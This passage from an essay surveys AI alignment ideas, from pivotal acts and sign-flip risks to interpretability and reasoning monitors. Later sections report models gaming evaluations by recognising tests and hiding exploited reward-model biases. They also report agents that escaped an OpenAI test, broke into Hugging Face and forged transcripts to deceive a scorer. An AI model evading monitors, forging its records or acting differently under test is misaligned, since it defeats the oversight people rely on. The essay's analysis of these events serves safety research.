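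Pivotal acts are an especially hard case. Suppose only one of the million plans would protect the world from later AGIs. The quantilizer also has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that plan. Lowering *q* raises the chances of the good plan and the disaster by the same factor. The method works best when good plans are already common, and ordinary human behaviour probably doesn't include many that would protect the world from AGI.

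Other rules on the 2022 list are harder to put into mathematics. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have few effects beyond those its task requires, but an AI that tried to minimize its impact might freeze the universe in place, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died so that the cure changed as little as possible. Another rule separates the component that finds plans from the one that checks whether a plan has long-range effects. The checker can only output yes or no, and the planner doesn't use its outputs to shape the plan. That should help avoid the conflict between actor and grader that Turner described. Christiano doubted that a list of principles was the right way to approach corrigibility, and preferred to look for a basic difference between AIs that report their mistakes and AIs that hide them.

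### Keeping minds out of the AI's thoughts

Behaviorism, the rule against detailed models of minds, came from the observation that some pivotal acts might require only engineering. The 2022 list adds that an AI without such models could avoid a dangerous suspicion, that hostile aliens have it in a box and will give it the worst possible reward unless it manipulates its operators. Several other rules might stop an AI from acting on this suspicion, but an AI that doesn't model other minds wouldn't form it. A sufficiently accurate model of a mind might also be conscious, or be a dangerous mind itself.

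Ramana Kumar and Garrabrant took up the idea in "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), which argued that researchers should put more work into AGI that doesn't rely on modelling people. In their example, an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AGI works without models of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence that it is good. An AGI that models people well may have found a design that merely appeals to them.

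Behaviorism and single-field searches fit today's leading models poorly, because those models learn from enormous amounts of human writing on nearly every subject. Developers could follow these rules more easily in narrower systems, perhaps ones trained only on physics or chemistry, but it is unclear whether such a system could do anything pivotal.

### Does the first AGI have to stop the next?

In 2022, Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was an AGI burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required and said he didn't advocate it. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything strong enough to stop every other AGI project is too strong to be safe just because its abilities are limited.

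In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against having the first group with a safe AGI shut the others down by force. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that some project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let them all continue. But a company planning a forcible shutdown would have to recruit people willing to sabotage its competitors, and would find it hard to keep their trust in one another. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and race to build AGI first. Critch thought the company would do better to convince influential outsiders that regulation was necessary, using the surprising abilities it would probably develop before it reached AGI. He did want humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers weren't the ones planning to build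 them.

Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many states and companies could each supply part of a pivotal change. His example was a much more secure internet, with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in a comment, asking how anyone would monitor every computer and what violence countries would face if they refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are, and that vague plans only sound less scary. This is a good answer to the example, which Critch had admitted was incomplete, but it doesn't address his main claim that a plan is safer when no single company controls it.

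A commenter there separated two meanings of "safer". An action may be less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. US regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the risk that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing did far more harm. An AGI project that refused to attempt a pivotal act might make the same mistake.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could lower the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. He expected AI to speed up alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous, and he expected people to be able to check its proposals because in almost every field checking an idea is much easier than coming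 up with it. He also objected on political grounds that a lab with enough power to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy would need unusual success, but was more likely to work than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied.

Much of this depends on how suddenly AGI arrives. If one project pulls far ahead within months, what it does next may decide the outcome. If many projects improve gradually together, smaller measures have time to add up. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a critic argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI is too new for such generalizations to be decisive. The critic then gave the example of a nuclear power plant, whose safety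 comes mostly from many layers of defence. Neither Critch nor Christiano gives a reason to prefer more dangerous thinking when less would do. They dispute how much the first AGI has to accomplish, and if they are right, a weaker AGI would be enough.

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a solution that needs no AGI. In November 2021 he thought that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. The website for his book with Soares has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told *The New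 York Times* that he would count the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Such a treaty is closer to Critch's process than to a pivotal act. It also takes minimality to its limit, since no AI has to think about the problem. But he could support a treaty and still believe that an AGI project would need a pivotal act if the treaty failed.

Events in 2026 support Critch and Christiano's claim that serious warning signs would come before any takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and started hacking other companies in July. These events don't settle whether companies and governments will respond strongly enough.

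### Limits on capability

In response, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Labs would share one measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how smart superintelligence may get and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

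OpenAI's limits resemble minimality but work differently, and the resemblance doesn't mean that OpenAI took the idea from Arbital. OpenAI's limits would cap an AI's general ability and rise as safeguards improved. Minimality restricts the kinds of thinking an AI does on a particular job, and would still apply to an AI far below any cap.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarizes his objections. Each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. A cap would also apply only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and labs would compensate with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity),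 at about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warned that relying on reinforcement learning might be more dangerous. Anyone who favours mild optimization has reason to agree, because rewarding ever higher scores could produce AIs that search harder for extreme solutions.

### One sign error away

Limits on an AI's power make extinction less likely, but some outcomes could be worse than extinction. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last updated in December 2017, Yudkowsky wants AGI designs to be far from any that would produce such an outcome. Suppose programmers could write down everything people value as a function *V* that scores every possible future. An AI that maximized *V* would bring about the best future it could, but with a minus sign in front of *V*, it would use the same knowledge to bring about the worst. A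 blackmailer with access to *V* would also know exactly what to threaten.

Sign errors of this kind do happen. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped a second sign, and the two errors together preserved the part of training that kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

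The bug turned the strongest prohibition into the model's goal, though GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm and the ratings used to train it were nowhere near a full description of human values. It also illustrates Yudkowsky's advice that people labeling examples for an AI should give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If the raters had scored explicit text no lower than dull text, the bug would not have rewarded explicit text more than dull text.

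Yudkowsky accepts that any powerful AI will be a few errors away from causing extinction, because anything strong enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. Designers can try to prevent those errors, just as engineers try to prevent a calculator that should answer 34 from answering −34. Most simple goals, taken to extremes, would kill everyone but wouldn't cause outcomes worse than death. An AI needs particular information to cause those, and designers can leave it out.

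The need to keep an AI's design far from outcomes worse than death counts against teaching an early AGI all human values, since anything that identifies the whole of human value, *V*, also identifies its minimum. Yudkowsky prefers a Task AGI that avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved. Flipping the sign of its goal wouldn't pick out any future that people would consider worse than paperclips. The 2022 list repeats the rule even though behaviorism should already protect the AI from blackmail, because the attempt at behaviorism might fail.

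Yudkowsky also considered giving the AI a decoy by making its goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes one meaningless event, the existence of a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it, the worst possible outcome. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper, and a blackmailer would likewise threaten to make the paper. But an AI able to design its own successor would notice that nobody has any reason to make this paper except that *W* penalizes it. The easiest way to prevent the paper is to leave *W* out of the successor's goal, leaving only *V*. Designers could instead choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that the AI had a reason to keep *W*. They would then have to weight *W* so that preventing the event took little effort and didn't lead the AI to neglect *V*.

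The separation principle conflicts with a promising approach to training. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by teaching models the ethical reasoning behind good behaviour, which gives a model more of the information that Yudkowsky wanted to withhold. Today's language models can't satisfy the strict principle because they already contain a lot of information about what people dread, since people write about it. They might satisfy a weaker principle, which allows a model to have this information as long as it plays no part in the model's goals. Checking this would require developers to know how a model represents its goals.

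## Understanding how the AI thinks

The understandability principle is the claim that people are more likely to align their AI the more they understand what happens inside it. For instance, looking inside a model might reveal why it scores perfectly on a blackmail test. On Arbital, the principle supports design goals such as making an AI store its preferences explicitly.

Yudkowsky concedes that the claim is so broad that it may be an "applause light", a statement that people cheer because almost nobody would deny it. The only opponents he knew of rejected either orthogonality or the view that value is fragile, meaning that most goals would produce a future worth very little even to broad-minded people. They doubt that alignment needs deliberate design, so their objection is not specifically to understanding the AI.

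The principle is harder to follow when making an AI understandable reduces its performance. Researchers have made some progress on networks that are interpretable by design. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Yudkowsky gives no rule for how much performance a developer should give up.

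### What expected utility explains

Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that insight into the deep structure of an AI's thinking makes alignment more likely. He called this the effability principle. Knowing what one part of a program does is understanding in the broad sense, but effability requires ideas about how thinking works in general, such as his example of expected utility.

An agent that maximizes expected utility scores each action *a* as follows:

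EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P is the agent's estimate of the probability that *a* leads to outcome *o*, U is the utility the agent assigns to *o*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose a chess program has a U of 1 for winning and 0 for anything else. At first it estimates that sacrificing its queen would win 20 percent of the time and a quieter move 50 percent, so it plays the quieter move. After many more games, it raises its estimate for the sacrifice to 70 percent and gives up the queen, even though U hasn't changed.

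Someone who understands expected utility can ask for a program whose goal is always to win and which learns only by updating its beliefs, represented by the probability function P. People who have never separated preferences from beliefs may think that an agent in a changing world has to revise everything, including its goals. To them, an AI with fixed preferences sounds like one that repeats the same moves forever and is too stupid to do much good or harm. Yudkowsky says this argument has come up many times.

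Yudkowsky also argues from coherence theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that if a strategy isn't plainly worse than some alternative, it can be described as the strategy of an agent with consistent probabilities and a utility function. He infers that a very capable AI will probably end up with something like a utility function even if nobody writes one. He would prefer developers to write it deliberately, so that they know what it contains.

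### Whether more such ideas exist

Yudkowsky argues that if other ideas as basic as expected utility remain undiscovered, alignment could be much harder or doomed to fail. He imagines someone attempting a pivotal act with a large reinforcement learner without knowing what its goals are or where it stores them. That person might succeed with enough monitoring, tripwires and caution, but Yudkowsky wouldn't recommend trying.

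Expected utility is weak evidence that more such ideas exist, because it is a single example that Yudkowsky picked in hindsight as one that worked. He presents the principle as partly a hope. Even a modest chance that lacking such an idea would prove fatal could justify looking for one, though it gives no reason to expect the search to succeed.

It is also unclear whether such ideas would apply to trained networks. A programmer can write U into a chess program in one place, but nobody writes it into a language model, and training may not keep goals and beliefs separate. The coherence theorems concern choices, so an AI could satisfy them without any component that corresponds to U. The theorems give a developer some idea of what pattern to expect in the AI's behaviour, but not where to look for U in the network.

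Expected utility has so far been more useful for ruling out designs than for finding one that works. It helped Soares and colleagues find mistakes in designs for a shutdown button, but it didn't give them a working button.

### Supervising behaviour instead

The chief rival to effability on Arbital is the supervisability principle, which starts from what developers can check. Developers already accept human behaviour as a standard, and an AI's behaviour is the only thing about it that they can train by direct comparison with that standard. On this view, they should make the comparison as faithful as possible and worry less about the AI's internal pieces, which nobody can test in the same way. Supporters of both principles value understanding the AI but would start with different facts about it.

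Supervisability has a good deal in its favour. A rater can often tell which of two replies a decent person would give, but nobody has a record of a decent person's thoughts to compare with a network's. Training on examples has also worked without a theory of where a model's goals are located, as when Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a median human would want, but he remains very worried about future models.

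A supporter of effability can reply that two agents, like Turner's two children, may behave alike for different reasons and begin to behave differently only later. We also can't compare an AI with people when it takes on a job that nobody has done, such as a pivotal act.

Behaviour can mislead developers even in ordinary testing. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The subtraction can have side effects, so the true rate is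 uncertain, but a developer who looked only at behaviour would have recorded a rate of 0 percent. The method required little insight into how the model thinks, so this example supports understandability more than effability.

### Work that has to start early

The search for effability motivated much of MIRI's agent foundations programme, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason and choose. Researchers who prioritise supervisability favour better human ratings, better demonstrations and closer checks on what models do. Both groups can use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

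Yudkowsky thought work on agent foundations had to start early because each deep idea may depend on the one before it. Suppose alignment needs five ideas, each of which takes four years and builds on the last. They would then take 20 years, however many people worked on them. If the ideas were independent, five teams could finish in four years.

Nanda and colleagues want research to produce useful results within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. They are sceptical of long-term projects without milestones and think frequent feedback speeds up research over any period. But if the ideas depend on one another, choosing shorter projects won't remove that dependence. Yudkowsky's argument was easier to act on in 2016, when more time was left, and it is less useful to someone who expects AGI before the sequence could be completed.

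### Reading a trained network

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes a way to turn these into English. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it doesn't have to be true.

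The researchers used this method to look for unwritten suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. They ran the model on 16 evaluations and, for each transcript, obtained descriptions at 50 random points in its response. If any of the 50 mentioned a test, they counted the transcript as aware. In a control set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

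Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings moved as expected. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered it accordingly. A reading of 20 percent still doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time. The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that isn't in the text. Broad themes, and claims that recur at several points, are more reliable.

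In one blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A perfect score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of what a model would do if it believed the situation was real.

In a second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on fabricated documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors given the descriptions could identify the cause without access to the training data. However, when Fraser-Taliente's team trained the method on a later layer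 of the network, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. An auditor who had picked that layer could have missed the cause, so a model may be misaligned even if the descriptions show no sign of it.

These results make models understandable in the broad sense, and developers can act on them. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions led the team to faulty training data. But the results are facts about particular models and don't explain how a network organizes its beliefs and goals. The networks that write the descriptions are also as opaque as the one they describe.

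Work on individual neurons comes a little closer to effability. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that about 90 percent of its "neuron poles" have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A neuron often develops by coming to detect related things. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

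Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, it is a general insight into how networks store concepts, the kind the effability principle recommends seeking. It still falls short of the expected-utility example, because someone could know what every neuron detects without knowing the model's goals.

### Whether interpretability can catch deception

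In 2025 researchers disagreed about how reliable such methods could be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic. He said that working out what models are thinking was of overriding importance, and credited researchers such as Chris Olah with opening up systems that people had long assumed were impenetrable.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research won't produce a highly reliable way to monitor superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other method. He wanted interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. He also thought people held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. A commenter on the piece pointed out that a model might learn to hide its intentions from interpretability tools too, but thought the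 tools could still help people align AI step by step.

Nanda came to favor probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called them "really boring" but said they actually work. In his introduction to the interview, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

By December 2025 Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a long list of candidate concepts. The team expected classifiers built from these concepts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now chooses a practical task, tries the simplest method first and judges its tools by the results. It still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

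*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a practice task had stopped tracking the real goal. This gap is serious because a lie detector could pass every test on today's models and fail on one that lies more skilfully. A supporter of effability would say that researchers need a theory of deception to know when to stop trusting the detector, though nobody has such a theory yet. The field as a whole had not followed DeepMind. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on the older approach, reverse engineering.

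### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Supervisability and understandability conflict here. Someone who wants the closest possible supervision might penalize bad reasoning as well as bad answers. But those penalties could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before, which would make the reasoning uninformative.

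When AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI later said the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to forge or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale forgeries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and as far as the reports show, nobody examined its activations.

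Henry concludes that nobody had interpreted the model's thinking, which doesn't mean it can't be interpreted. That is fair, but the tools to do so might not have been ready. Seven months earlier, Nanda and colleagues had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps.

Written reasoning may also become less useful. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warned that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

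Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One candidate tool reads concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that an improved version more reliably detects the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Such monitors would provide understandability because they could flag a dangerous thought without a theory of why the model had it. Lindsey also describes new research that characterizes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. This could lead to effability if researchers found a division in trained networks as useful as the one between beliefs and preferences.
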